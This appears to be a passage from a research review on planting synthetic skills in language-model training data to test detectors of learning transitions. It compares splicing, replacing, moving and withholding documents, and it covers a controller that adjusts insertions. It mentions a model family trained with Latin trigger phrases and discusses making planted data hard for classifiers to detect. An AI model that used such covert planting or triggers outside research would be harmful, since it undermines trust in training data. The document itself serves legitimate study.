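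Wei and colleagues found no loss of general ability in the perturbed models. To check whether the insertions interfered with each other, they trained three more 1-billion-parameter models, each with only one group of insertions (copyright, privacy or test questions). On each group, the model trained with all the insertions behaved like the model trained with that group alone. This comparison used complete pretraining runs, so it could have revealed interactions that develop too slowly to appear in a 100-step test. But it tested for interference only between large groups, and Wei and colleagues note that checking every possible interaction would be impractical.

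One result shows that planted data can still harm closely related abilities. WinoGrande is a benchmark in which the model chooses which of two nouns fits a blank in a sentence. The perturbed models had trained on some WinoGrande questions with the right answers, but they did worse than the standard models on questions they had never seen. They did even worse on near-identical counterparts of the questions in their training data. A researcher who plants a skill that resembles a natural ability should therefore test that ability directly, since an average over many benchmarks could hide the damage.

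Other developers have released models with planted data, including *Gaperon* (2025), an English–French family trained with Latin trigger phrases that switch the output language. Researchers can use such models to study the planted behaviour, but they also need a matching run without the planted data to find out how the planting affected the rest of training.

### Competition for capacity

Larger amounts of planted data can have very different effects. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies into web text. Each biography gave an invented person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They varied the model size and the share of biographies in the mix, then tested how many of these facts the model could complete.

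They explain the results with the knapsack problem, in which someone with a limited bag packs the items that give the most value for their weight. A model can store only so much information, so the best way to lower its average loss is to store whatever lowers it most per bit. If biographies make up a share r of the data and each fact comes up with probability p within them, each bit spent on facts lowers the loss by rp. The loss on web text follows a power law: it falls towards a floor as A·M^−α, where M is the capacity spent on it and A and α are constants. Storing facts becomes worthwhile once

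$$r\,p > (1-r)\,A\,\alpha\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

The right-hand side is the value of using one more bit of capacity for web text. It is high for a small model, which still has common patterns of language to learn, and falls as capacity grows. A model below the threshold should learn none of the biographies, even if it has room for them. Just above the threshold, it should use all its additional capacity for them until it has stored every fact. For small r, the model size at the threshold is proportional to (1/rp)^(1/(α+1)). Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283, so if the planted share were halved, a model would have to be about 1.7 times as large to learn the facts.

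Their experiments broadly fit this account. With 320,000 biographies, models with 70 million parameters got 0.4% of the facts right at planted shares of 10% to 20%. Accuracy was 0.8% at a share of 25%, 7.3% at 30%, 27.5% at 35% and 58.1% at 45%. These figures are averages over three random seeds. With 1.28 million biographies, models with 410 million parameters got almost nothing right at shares up to 30%, and about 80% at 40%. Training for longer barely helped. At a share of 20%, the smaller model had still learned almost nothing after about 3,000 exposures to each biography.

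Gu and colleagues use "phase transition" to mean a change across a threshold in planted share or model size, found by comparing finished runs, rather than a change during a single run. A model above the threshold might learn the facts suddenly or over a long period, so the results don't show how sharp a transition a detector would measure as a model learned a planted skill.

The results affect the design of a planted case because the model may never learn the skill if the planted share is too low for its size. The entity comparison study had a similar threshold, between planted shares of 0.01% and 0.1%. If the model hasn't learned the skill, a detector that gives no alarm is correct, so the researcher has to confirm that the model learned it before counting a missing alarm as a failure.

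A task as small as the lookup table should compete only slightly for capacity. The table contains 1,024 answers of 5 bits each, or 5,120 bits. Gu and colleagues cite an estimate that models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, which would be 140 million bits for a model with 70 million parameters. The table would take up less than 0.004% of that. Each entry also appears about once every 4 million tokens, about 40 times as often as each biography in the 20% mixture, which appeared about once every 170 million tokens and which the small model failed to learn.

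Heavy planting can harm the rest of the run even when the model doesn't learn the planted material. When biographies made up 30% of the training tokens, the 410-million-parameter model got almost none of them right. Its loss on web text was still 0.05 nats higher than when it was trained without them, and its average benchmark accuracy was about 2 points lower. This may be partly because the total number of training tokens was fixed, so the biographies replaced 30% of the web text.

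### Repeated data and induction heads

Planted examples often repeat, and earlier work found that repetition can do disproportionate harm. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens. In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% were copies of a small sample. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform only about as well as a model half its size.

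The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repetitions, where the model's loss on the repeated sample approached zero. A few repetitions did little harm, and so did a very large number. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in the middle range the model can just about memorise the sample, but only by using much of its capacity.

They also found that repetition harmed copying more than the average loss indicated. They measured each effect as a reduction in effective size, meaning how much smaller a model trained on unique data would have to be to do equally badly. With 3% of the tokens repeated the most harmful number of times, the loss on ordinary text corresponded to a reduction of at most 15%. For a measure of induction heads, the reduction averaged 32%. On a paragraph of *Harry Potter* copied 11 times, models could do as badly as ones a third of their size. This damage would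 matter to someone who uses induction heads to test a detector.

Later insertions have been much smaller. Wei and colleagues cite this work as a reason for keeping theirs to a small fraction of the corpus. At 0.08% they found no general decline, although some texts appeared 256 times. But their general tests were standard benchmarks, which might not reveal a change in when or how well induction heads formed. Each entry in the lookup table repeats far more often, about 5,000 times in 20,000 steps. Severe damage still seems unlikely, because the model can memorise the table quickly and the whole table makes up only about 0.1% of the data, compared with the 3% at which Hernandez and colleagues found these effects on copying. A researcher could check this by measuring the induction heads directly.

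### Synthetic data that helps later learning

Synthetic data can also speed up learning from ordinary text. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic sequences for 500 steps before any natural text. The sequences came from 1,000 small recurrent neural networks with random parameters. These sequences looked like noise, but each token depended on the ones before it.

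The researchers then trained models on web text with some passages replaced by random tokens. A model with about a billion parameters that first trained on 65 million tokens of the synthetic data needed up to 49% fewer text tokens to reach the same loss as a model without this stage. Starting with independent random tokens had almost no effect, and neither did starting with sequences that matched only the short-range statistics of the synthetic data, such as how often each group of three tokens occurred. The benefit came from the longer-range structure. Guo and colleagues also describe 2025 work by Hu and colleagues, in which training on sequences of matched brackets sped up later language learning.

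Much of the effect appeared only during text training, as the models that had started with synthetic data gradually learned to pay less attention from one corrupted token to another. This difference was absent when text training began, so a test run right after the synthetic stage would have missed it.

This is a much stronger intervention than planting a skill at a share of 0.1%, because the model trained on nothing but synthetic data for its first 500 steps, starting from random parameters. The experiment shows that synthetic data can have lasting effects on ordinary learning even when the two share no content, but it doesn't show that a lookup table would change how a model learns language. A researcher who plants a skill early in training has more reason to check for such effects than one who plants it halfway through.

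### What matching averages leave open

Two runs can have nearly identical average losses and still differ in ways that change a detector's results. Suppose a natural ability lowers the loss by 1 nat on 0.1% of tokens, and a planted skill delays the ability's appearance from step 40,000 to step 45,000. Both models have the ability by the end of training, and their final losses are the same. At step 42,000 the average losses differ by only 0.001 nats, which is less than the final gap of 0.0012 nats between the two runs that Bordt and Pawelczyk compared. But a detector whose probe set included a few dozen of the affected tokens would place the transition 5,000 steps later in the planted run.

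Benchmarks have the same weakness. If 50 of 10,000 questions depend on some ability, and accuracy on those 50 falls from 80% to 40%, the model gets 20 fewer answers right and its overall score drops by 0.2 percentage points, which is well within the margin of error.

Detectors that read gradients or parameters may be more sensitive to planted data than any average of losses. Bordt and Pawelczyk report that gradient sizes in their two runs stayed comparable, but that the step-by-step patterns matched less closely than the losses did.

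The researcher can also make the opposite mistake and blame the planted skill for a shift it didn't cause. Any change to the training data, however harmless, gives the two models slightly different parameters, and small differences can grow over thousands of steps. A detector might then place a boundary (the step where it dates a transition) earlier or later in the planted run. Before she attributes that shift to the skill, she needs to know how much boundaries move for unrelated reasons.

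### Comparing a planted run with its twin

The most direct check is to apply the detector to both the planted run and its twin, an otherwise identical run that keeps the ordinary text the planted examples replaced. The researcher fixes the detector's settings in advance and uses the same probe set of ordinary text for both runs. She then excludes the planted skill's own boundary, matches the remaining boundaries across the two runs, and records how many steps apart each pair is. She also counts the boundaries that appear in only one run.

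Both runs should be identical until the insertion time. If they are not, the difference comes from the hardware or software, and she can use its size as a first estimate of the noise. She can also save computing time by training one run up to the insertion time and then splitting it in two.

A researcher can easily set aside the planted boundary when the detector uses losses on chosen examples, because she can leave the planted examples out of the probe set. This is harder when the detector analyses all the parameters together. She may then have to ignore every alarm from when the planted data is inserted until the model learns the skill, including any caused by natural transitions.

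To measure ordinary variation, she can add a third run that replaces the planted examples with other ordinary text. If its boundaries move as far from the twin's as the planted run's do, replacing any text would have had the same effect. She repeats the comparison with several seeds because the timing of transitions varies a lot between them. Comparing each planted run with its own twin is better than comparing the averages of two groups, because differences between seeds could easily hide a delay of 1,000 steps.

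Suppose that across five seeds the third run moves a boundary by up to 400 steps in either direction, while the planted run delays it by about 2,500 steps every time. The planted skill is then the likely cause. If the planted run moves the boundary by only 300 steps, sometimes earlier and sometimes later, there is no sign of a disturbance. With so few seeds, the direction of the shift alone would be weak evidence, because five shifts would all go the same way by chance one time in 16, and six would one time in 32. Checkpoints also have to be closer together than the shifts she wants to measure.

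The published comparisons do not quite perform this check. Bordt and Pawelczyk compared the losses, gradients, weights and benchmark scores of a nearly ideal pair of runs, but they had only one seed and did not run a transition detector. Wei and colleagues compared memorisation and general ability rather than the timing of transitions. However, both teams have released their models, and Wei and colleagues have also released intermediate training checkpoints.

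The Hubble models would also let researchers test whether a detector reacts to the change in training data itself. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters, inserting the text during only one half or one quarter of training. In some of these runs the insertions began partway through, and in others they stopped partway through. A detector that gave an alarm each time the insertions began or ended, whatever the model had learned by then, would probably be detecting the change in data.

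## More naturalistic insertions and what they cost

The mildest way to make a planted skill less conspicuous is to rewrite the lookup table in everyday words, and the most radical is to leave the text alone and shift the onset of an ability that the model would learn anyway. In all of these designs, the more a skill resembles what the model already learns from the corpus, the less certain researchers can be about when the model began to learn it. A model can't start learning a random lookup table before insertion, because ordinary text contains no clues to its answers, but it may have been picking up parts of long division since the first training step.

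### A random table in ordinary words

The researcher can keep the random table but replace its reserved symbols with 32 first names, 32 goods and 32 towns that are all common in the corpus. The table assigns a town to each of the 1,024 combinations of name and goods, and she writes sentences such as "Martha sells her apples in Leeds". The planted data then shares its embedding rows with the rest of the corpus, and the timing is as certain as before.

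A repeated sentence pattern would still make the examples easy to detect, so the wording has to vary too. Gu and colleagues used five sentence templates for each of the five facts in their synthetic biographies, and shuffled the sentences each time. That allows 375,000 versions of one biography, but a classifier that looks only at the text needs to recognise just 25 templates. Gu and colleagues also built a second dataset by having a language model paraphrase the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 real Wikipedia biographies, ten times each. Paraphrasing removes the templates, although the model may introduce recognisable patterns of its own.

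Varied wording makes it harder to tell when a model acquired the inserted material, because the model can succeed with one form of a question and fail with another. Wei and colleagues trained extra Hubble models on paraphrases of the inserted biographies and test questions. These models could supply personal details in reply to new prompts. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the 8-billion-parameter version did better at high repetition counts than a model trained on exact copies. But the models could not answer questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on paraphrases of them. With WinoGrande, the team inserted some questions as sentences with the blank filled in and others as multiple-choice questions. When tested in the other format, the models were less accurate on these questions than on questions left out of training. An acquisition time measured with one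 question format may therefore be wrong for another.

Planting entries at natural frequencies would spread the learning over more steps. Chan and colleagues found that giving all countries the same frequency can remove a stage of learning, which is one reason to make some table entries common and others rare. If each entry's frequency were inversely proportional to its rank, with 250 planted examples per step, the most common entry would appear about 33 times per step and the rarest about once every 31 steps. If the model needed 100 exposures to learn an entry, it would learn the most common one in about 3 steps and the rarest in about 3,100. The average loss would fall over thousands of steps, even if the loss on each entry fell abruptly.

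A model might never learn some rare entries. Gu and colleagues trained models with 410 million parameters on random subsets of a set of 1.28 million biographies, with biographies always making up 20% of the training data. A model trained on 720,000 biographies got 39.8% of the facts in the full set right. Accuracy was only 1.2% with 800,000 biographies, although each one appeared only slightly less often.

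Noise in the answers shrinks the fall in loss only moderately, while having fewer possible answers shrinks it more. If there are only two towns, and a tenth of the sentences name the wrong one, the loss can fall by at most 0.37 nats instead of 3.47. For the same number of examples, this would make the eigenvalue in Hennick and Corlouer's detector nearly 90 times smaller.

None of these changes makes the table less isolated from other skills. To do that, the researcher has to plant a skill that reuses abilities the model gets from ordinary text, which makes it less certain when the model learned the skill. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's mathematics experiment, for example, ordinary text had already taught the model part of the planted skill. A twin run can measure this head start. The planted data began to help at the step where the planted run pulls ahead of its twin, but the model had begun to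 learn parts of the skill before that.

### Splicing texts between real documents

Language models train on sequences of fixed length, which developers usually make by joining documents end to end with a marker between them. To insert a text, Wei and colleagues picked a random sequence and placed the text between two of its documents, with a marker on each side. They then trimmed the sequence to its original length, keeping the inserted text whole. Each planted text has ordinary documents around it, so the researcher doesn't need whole sequences or batches of planted material. The rest of the data stays almost identical to the twin's.

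With this design, researchers know when the model was trained on each text, provided that the text doesn't also occur elsewhere in the corpus. The team searched for matches and removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total. They also randomly assigned each text to appear between 0 and 256 times. The texts with zero copies make a good comparison group because they differ from the inserted ones only by chance. A text-only classifier can't separate the two groups by topic or style, although it could in the flawed privacy tests that Das and colleagues examined. It could still distinguish the inserted texts as a whole from ordinary web pages.

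The splicing procedure also leaves two small traces. Inserted texts never continue from one sequence into the next, as ordinary documents often do, and no sequence contains more than one of them. Inserted texts in Hubble average about 98 tokens. If sequences are 2,048 tokens long, a boundary would cut through roughly one in twenty ordinary documents of that length. Random placement in the 100-billion-token corpus would put two or more inserted texts in each of nearly 7,000 sequences.

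These marks are weak evidence that any single text was planted, since most short documents are also uncut. The researcher could avoid them by adding the planted texts to the pool before joining the documents into sequences. But every later document would then shift position, and the planted run's batches would no longer match those of its twin.

Researchers can know when a model was exposed to a planted skill without knowing whether it kept the skill. In the Hubble runs where insertions stopped after the first quarter of training, the final model had not retained the inserted texts. A model that received all the insertions in the last quarter remembered more than one that received them throughout training. Researchers have to keep testing for a planted skill after it stops appearing in the data, because a detector might correctly report a second change when the model forgets it.

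### Replacing what the corpus teaches

Splicing adds examples to a corpus that may already contain natural examples of the skill. Gu and colleagues instead replaced natural examples in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. They swapped every document containing the word "slope" for synthetic worked examples of calculating the slope of the line through two points. They drew the coordinates at random from 0 to 99 and chose randomly from five question templates and five step-by-step answer templates that GPT-4o had written. They then mixed the modified collection with general web text.

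The planted skill uses ordinary mathematical vocabulary and shares subtraction, division and simplifying fractions with the rest of the collection. It is also a rule that a model can apply to new cases. A typical run included fewer than 3.5 million of the 99 million possible questions, yet the model answered 60% of random test questions correctly. In a second task, finding the largest of 30 numbers, a 70-million-parameter model reached the same accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples.

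Replacement makes exposure to the skill easier to control, because the model can't learn about slopes from leftover textbook pages in that collection. The control is incomplete, since Gu and colleagues describe no similar filtering of the general web text, which presumably also teaches slope. Filtering by one word can also miss relevant pages, such as those that use "gradient" instead, and remove irrelevant ones.

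The replacements were also much more uniform than the original pages. Real pages about slope include mistakes, digressions and many uses of the word, while these examples all solve the same problem in one of five ways. However, one of the five answer templates, as printed in the paper, contains a mistake. It inverts the fraction in its last step of working, then gives the correct final answer.

These experiments used the modified data from the start of training and compared finished models, so they had no insertion time. A researcher could turn the design into a positive control by leaving out the original documents from the start and introducing the worked examples at a chosen step. The timing would then be fairly certain for the full calculation, but not for the arithmetic it depends on.

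### Moving natural documents

A researcher can also change when a model reads natural documents, without writing any text herself. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe a general method with three stages:

1. Select test questions on which the model shows the behaviour of interest at some checkpoint.
2. Find the training documents just before that checkpoint that seem relevant to those questions.
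3. Change those documents, retrain from the previous checkpoint, and compare the result with the original.

They applied it to OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. For facts, they used questions that pair a subject with an object, such as France with Paris. They counted a fact as learned at the first checkpoint where the model answered correctly, provided it also did so at every later checkpoint up to step 10,000 for the small model or 30,000 for the large one. They then retrained over 500 steps for the small model or 150 for the large one, with the original optimiser state and learning rate.

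They tried to suppress learning by replacing relevant documents with unrelated ones from the next stretch of training. When they replaced only documents that mentioned both a fact's subject and its object, 0.5% to 4.7% of the total, accuracy fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either one, 17.3% to 43.7% of the total. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case.

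To promote learning, they moved relevant documents from the next stretch of training into the current one. This affected 1.3% to 9.9% of documents and raised accuracy on the chosen facts in every setting, though never to 100%. They did the same with science exam questions, finding relevant documents by keyword search. On questions that the 7-billion-parameter model normally learned later, accuracy rose from 11.9% to 59.4%.

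The promotion experiment comes close to planting a skill using only natural text. The vocabulary, style, errors and ambiguity all come from real web pages, and more than 96% of the replacement documents had exactly as many tokens as the ones they replaced. A text-only classifier could still detect that certain names suddenly became more frequent, because the experiment moved the documents for many facts at once.

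The timing is much less certain than with a random table. The suppression results show that documents about the subject and object together don't fully explain when the model learns a fact. The model may have learned part of it from earlier documents or combined information from several. The searches were also imprecise. GPT-5 judged that only 9.8% to 61.3% of the sampled matches contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the dataset and search method.

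Nadkarni and colleagues repeated each run three to five times and found that accuracy varied even between runs on the original data with the same starting point and data order. They attribute this to the way training is divided among processors. On the three exam benchmarks, they had selected questions that the model learned at a particular checkpoint, but in reruns on the original data it answered only 78% to 90% of them correctly. The checkpoint at which a model learns a single natural fact therefore depends partly on chance, so a detector should be scored on groups of facts and over several runs.

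The same method allows smaller edits. In another experiment, the team changed the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, which reduced the model's gender bias. This leaves almost all of the text intact, but Nadkarni and colleagues warn that small edits may have no measurable effect, while replacing many documents also changes word frequencies and topics.

### Steering the model along a chosen curve

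The designs so far fix the data and let the model learn at its own pace. Bordt and Pawelczyk did the reverse in their knowledge experiment. They chose how quickly the model should learn and adjusted the data to match. They took four texts about fictional people and places, and generated 10,000 paraphrases of each. Every 1,000 steps, they measured the average probability that the model gave to the right answers on a set of questions about the texts. They compared this value v with a target p that rose in a straight line:

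$$p(s) = 0.08 \times \frac{s}{S}$$

Here, s is the current step and S is the total number of steps. The algorithm halved the number of texts for the next 1,000 steps if v was more than 5% above the target, and doubled it if v was more than 5% below. Because this caused temporary spikes, they later limited each change to 256 texts, and then to 64.

The algorithm inserted between about 0.1 and 0.8 million tokens per 1,000 steps, or 0.005% to 0.04% of the data, for a total of 26 million. At the end of training, the average probability was 0.05, below the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of the factual questions correctly.

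This approach could make a skill improve gradually along a known curve, which neither ordinary training nor a fixed share of planted data does. With a fixed share, a model may learn nothing for a long time and then improve quickly. The controller reduces exposure when the model is above the target curve and increases it when the model is below. It can lower performance as well as raise it because models tend to forget facts they stop seeing. If the skill is a simple rule that the model retains, the controller might only slow learning, not reverse it.

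A gradual gain would be a useful test for Hennick and Corlouer's detector, which may not distinguish steady learning from a sudden change.

The target curve has to suit the quantity that the detector measures, because a probability that rises linearly produces a loss that falls unevenly. Under Bordt and Pawelczyk's target, the probability is 0.0008 after 1% of training, 0.008 after 10% and 0.08 at the end. The corresponding losses are 7.1, 4.8 and 2.5 nats, so half of the fall in loss from the 1% mark to the end of training happens by the 10% mark. For a steady fall in loss, the target probability should grow by the same percentage in each equal interval of training.

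The measured probability was also less smooth than the target. Bordt and Pawelczyk describe it as highly noisy, and because it averages over four texts, it could hide sudden changes in single facts. A detector might respond to these fluctuations or to the changing amount of planted data. A researcher could separate the two by recording the insertion schedule and replaying it in runs with other random seeds, where only the models' learning would differ.

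### Withholding a subject or a language

The researcher could instead remove a natural subject, such as chemistry, or a language, such as Finnish, from the early part of training and bring it back at a chosen step. The text would then be entirely natural. The model would learn many related skills from it, some tokens would depend on several of those skills at once, and no part of the task would have artificially certain answers.

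The return of the withheld data would still be conspicuous, because the data mixture changes suddenly. Withholding a language can also bring back the problem of new tokens. If the language has its own script, many of its tokens would hardly occur before the chosen step, so their embedding rows would start to move much as the lookup table's did. A subject written in common words would mostly avoid this problem, though technical terms such as "covalent" might still reveal its return. The researcher could restore the subject gradually to soften the change, but the starting point would then be less definite.

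The main uncertainty about timing comes from the filter. Suppose chemistry makes up 1% of the corpus and the filter misses 1% of the chemistry text. With a million tokens per step, the model would still have trained on 2 million tokens of chemistry by step 20,000. It could also learn relevant things from cookery, medicine and news, which a chemistry filter would not remove.

Removing exact copies of a text from the training data is not enough to stop a model from reproducing it. Bordt and Pawelczyk found 1,000 passages that a baseline model could complete word for word, removed every exact copy from the training data, and trained their own model on the rest. It still completed 74.4% of the passages exactly. Many of these were software licences and other standard wording that exists in numerous near-copies, so the figure would probably be lower for more distinctive text.

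Smaller-scale experiments with facts suggest the same, since Nadkarni and colleagues kept the model from learning a fact only by replacing every document that named either entity in it. Those experiments covered at most 500 steps. Withholding a whole subject for 20,000 steps would require a much larger search and a new training run. The researcher would also need an otherwise identical run that included the subject throughout, to measure how withholding it affected the model's other abilities.

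Before restoring the subject, she should test the model on it. If accuracy is already well above chance, the model has learned part of the subject from other text, and restoring it changes the rate of learning rather than starting it.

### Delaying an ability without changing the text

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023; a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied induction heads) changed the training objective instead of the data. They trained BERT, an older type of language model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next word. In ordinary training, BERT's loss drops steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of this drop, the model suddenly develops syntactic attention, in which attention heads link words to their grammatical neighbours. Soon afterwards, it gets much better at telling grammatical sentences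 from ungrammatical ones.

To control syntactic attention, the team added a penalty to the loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

The first term is BERT's usual loss. D(xᵢ) is the set of words that depend grammatically on word xᵢ, according to an automatic parser. For each linked pair, γ is the sum of the largest attention weights that any head places on the link in each direction. λ suppresses syntactic attention when positive and promotes it when negative. In the main experiment, they set λ to 0.001 at the start of training, then to 0 at a chosen step to release the suppression.

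The table gives the usual loss and the accuracy on BLiMP, a test of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Each figure is an average over three random seeds.

| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
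| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

Briefly suppressing syntactic attention made it appear earlier and rise more sharply once the team stopped suppressing it. The resulting model was slightly better at 100,000 steps, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant at 300,000. Longer suppression made the rise later and smaller, and long enough suppression eliminated it.

Ending the suppression did the most harm around step 6,000, when a model that could not use syntactic attention was rapidly learning an alternative strategy that seemed to rely more on distant context. Models whose suppression ended during this change did worse on every measure of quality at 100,000 steps. Those whose suppression ended later lost less overall quality, but their syntactic attention never made its usual jump. The pattern was similar when Chen and colleagues compared all the models 50,000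 steps after suppression ended, so the later group's results were not just due to having less time to train without it.

The main advantage for testing detectors is that the training text stays the same, so a classifier that used only that text would have nothing to detect. The ability is also one that models acquire naturally. The *Mechanistic Data Attribution* experiments delayed the formation of induction heads in a related way, by ignoring the gradients from influential examples.

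The researcher still can't set the onset to any step she likes. In the best case, the release came at step 3,000, many thousands of steps before the jump in syntactic attention. If she suppresses syntactic attention long enough to delay the jump substantially, she also weakens or prevents the jump. She would therefore know that syntactic attention couldn't develop freely before the release, but she would have to measure when it appeared.

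The intervention also creates other changes that a detector might find. The alternative strategy produces its own break in the loss at about 6,000 steps, and an alarm there would be correct but unrelated to syntactic attention. Removing the penalty also changes the gradients immediately. To check whether a detector responds to this removal alone, the researcher could penalise attention between randomly chosen pairs of words in another run and remove that penalty at the same step.

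The researcher also has to understand the mechanism well enough to write a penalty for it, which limits the design to abilities that researchers have already studied, such as syntactic attention. The design would also need testing in models that predict the next word.

### Choosing among the designs

A random table written in ordinary words is probably the best first test of a detector, since it removes the most obvious clues and keeps the timing almost certain. Moving natural documents better tests whether the detector works on realistic material, but an apparent error of a few hundred steps might come from the reference date rather than the detector. The table compares all the designs.

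| Design | Clue that it removes or weakens | Certainty about timing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random table in ordinary words | New tokens; with further changes, fixed wording and large, sharp drops | High, because no other text contains the answers | Writing varied examples; the model may never learn rare entries |
| Skill that shares parts with others | Isolation from the rest of the data | Moderate, because the model may already know some parts | A twin run to measure the head start |
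| Splicing (Wei and colleagues) | Unusual surroundings | High for exposure, if no other copies exist | Searching the corpus for copies; a twin run |
| Replacing documents (Gu and colleagues) | Isolation from the rest of the data | Moderate, because other text may teach the same skill | Losing the original documents |
| Moving natural documents (Nadkarni and colleagues) | Artificial text and answers | Low for single facts, which vary between identical runs | Searching millions of documents; repeated short runs |
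| Steering with a controller (Bordt and Pawelczyk) | Sudden improvement | Approximate course known, with much noise | Regular testing and changes to the data during training |
| Withholding a subject | Artificial text and answers | Depends on how much the filter misses | Filtering the whole corpus; two full runs |
| Suppressing and releasing a mechanism (Chen and colleagues) | Any change in the text | Release time exact, but onset needs measuring | A known mechanism; several seeds; possible lasting damage |

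## How to check whether a planted skill can stand in for a natural one

Suppose test questions confirm that a model learned the original lookup table, but the detector gave no alarm even though its probe set included planted examples. The detector then missed a fall of 3.47 nats on tokens that little else was affecting. The researcher can reject it for isolated skills and has little reason to expect it to find fainter transitions of the same kind. She can't reject it for every kind of transition, because a detector built for changes that affect many abilities at once could miss one small table and still work for that purpose.

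If the detector does give an alarm, it works at that signal strength (the size of the change in whatever it measures, compared with normal fluctuations), provided it wouldn't have given the alarm anyway. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation Reveal About a Neural Network?* (2026) shows why this needs checking. One statistic detected 30 of 30 deliberate changes to training and gave no alarms in ten unchanged runs. Another detected 19 of 30 but also gave alarms in five of the ten unchanged runs. Even 30 out of 30 doesn't prove that a detector catches every change, since one that misses 9% of changes would still catch 30 in a row about one time in 17.

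Success in detecting one kind of change may not carry over to another. In the same study's tests on ResNet-18, an image classifier, the detector responded when the researchers froze part of the network but missed pruning, which removes connections, and reductions in the learning rate.

### Three uses of a positive control

It hardly matters that a planted skill is easy to detect when the researcher only wants to catch broken code. A bug that puts the checkpoints in the wrong order will probably make the detector fail on any skill, so she wants a skill that a working detector couldn't miss. But an easy skill won't reveal a bug that only makes the detector less sensitive.

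The objection limits what she can claim about the detector's sensitivity. The lookup table tests it on only one large effect, and a detector that finds a fall of 3.47 nats may miss one of 0.3. She can fix this by planting fainter skills, as long as natural gains differ from planted ones mainly in being fainter.

The objection that planted skills are too easy to detect is most serious when a researcher wants to rank detectors. If every detector finds the easy skill, the test can't rank them. If some respond to a clue that natural gains lack, such as new tokens, the ranking may even be reversed. The choice of skill therefore matters. In the addition experiment, digit position did not distinguish ordinary loss curves from POLCA, but carrying did.

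### Commutability

Laboratory medicine has a formal test for this problem. Hospitals measure the same substance with different instruments, and they check those instruments with reference materials such as processed serum. Processing can change how the serum reacts in one instrument but not in another. Two instruments might then give the same result for the reference material but different results for a patient's blood.

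A reference material is commutable if the results of two measurement methods have the same relationship on it as on patient samples. *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 1* (Miller, Schimmel and colleagues, 2018) takes this definition from the International Vocabulary of Metrology and explains how to test for commutability. Suppose method B reads about 10% higher than method A on patient samples. The reference material is commutable for this pair if B also reads about 10% higher on it, but not if B reads 20% lower, even if A's result is exactly right.

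Miller and colleagues recommend setting the largest acceptable difference in advance, based on how it would affect medical decisions, and using the same limit for every pair of methods. The material is commutable if the measured difference, including its margin of error, lies entirely within the limit, and not commutable if it lies entirely outside. If it crosses the limit, the result is indeterminate.

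Commutability is a property of a material for a particular pair of methods, as Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) point out in *Commutability study on three CRMs*. *Comparability of four clinical laboratory measurement methods for GGT* (2020) compared four routine tests for a liver enzyme with a reference method. Control materials from two quality-assessment programmes were commutable in only two of the four comparisons.

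Natural origin doesn't guarantee commutability either. *Exploring the standardization of human nasal antibody measurements* (2025) ran two antibody tests on 30 nasal swabs and used the results to predict the range in which a suitable standard should fall. Two purpose-made standards fell within that range, but the more concentrated samples of human serum fell outside it.

The equivalent rule for detectors is that they should agree and disagree on planted skills in the same pattern as on natural ones of similar strength. If detector A finds 80% of natural gains and detector B finds 40%, a planted skill that both find every time is a poor substitute for natural gains when comparing the two. Timing should match too. If A usually raises an alarm 2,000 steps before B on natural gains, it should do the same on planted skills.

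Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, found a case where the timing differed. Their prompts define made-up word endings for properties such as "big" and "many", and show three of the four possible combinations. The model has to form the fourth by combining the definitions, but it can instead wrongly copy an ending from the closest example. The team measured accuracy, and also blocked the model's attention to different parts of the prompt to see which part controlled its answer.

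During the ordinary pretraining of OLMo-2-7B, attention control shifted from the closest example to the question between 336 and 630 billion tokens, but accuracy didn't rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion. In Pythia-1.4B, finetuned directly on the task, the two changes happened together, or accuracy rose first. A detector based on attention control would therefore have given a long warning before the natural skill appeared, but little or none before the finetuned one. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ and because finetuning on a task is a much stronger intervention than planting it at a share of 0.1%.

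### Artificial bugs in software testing

Software researchers have compared artificial bugs with real ones for decades. They want to know how well a test suite, or set of tests, catches bugs, but nobody has a full list of the bugs in a program. So they make many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small artificial fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. The share of mutants that a test suite catches is its mutation score.

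*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared mutants with 357 real bugs from five Java programs. For 73% of the bugs, a test that exposed the bug also caught mutants that the earlier tests had missed. Another 10% would have needed stronger or new kinds of mutant. The remaining 17% had no suitable mutant, mostly because the programmer had used a faulty algorithm. Test suites with higher mutation scores also tended to catch more real bugs, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both suites ran.

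Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that larger test suites catch more faults of every kind. Most of the correlations they measured between mutation scores and real fault detection were 0.35 to 0.75, but these fell to about 0.05 to 0.20 among suites of equal size. Suites with the highest mutation scores still caught noticeably more real bugs than random suites of the same size.

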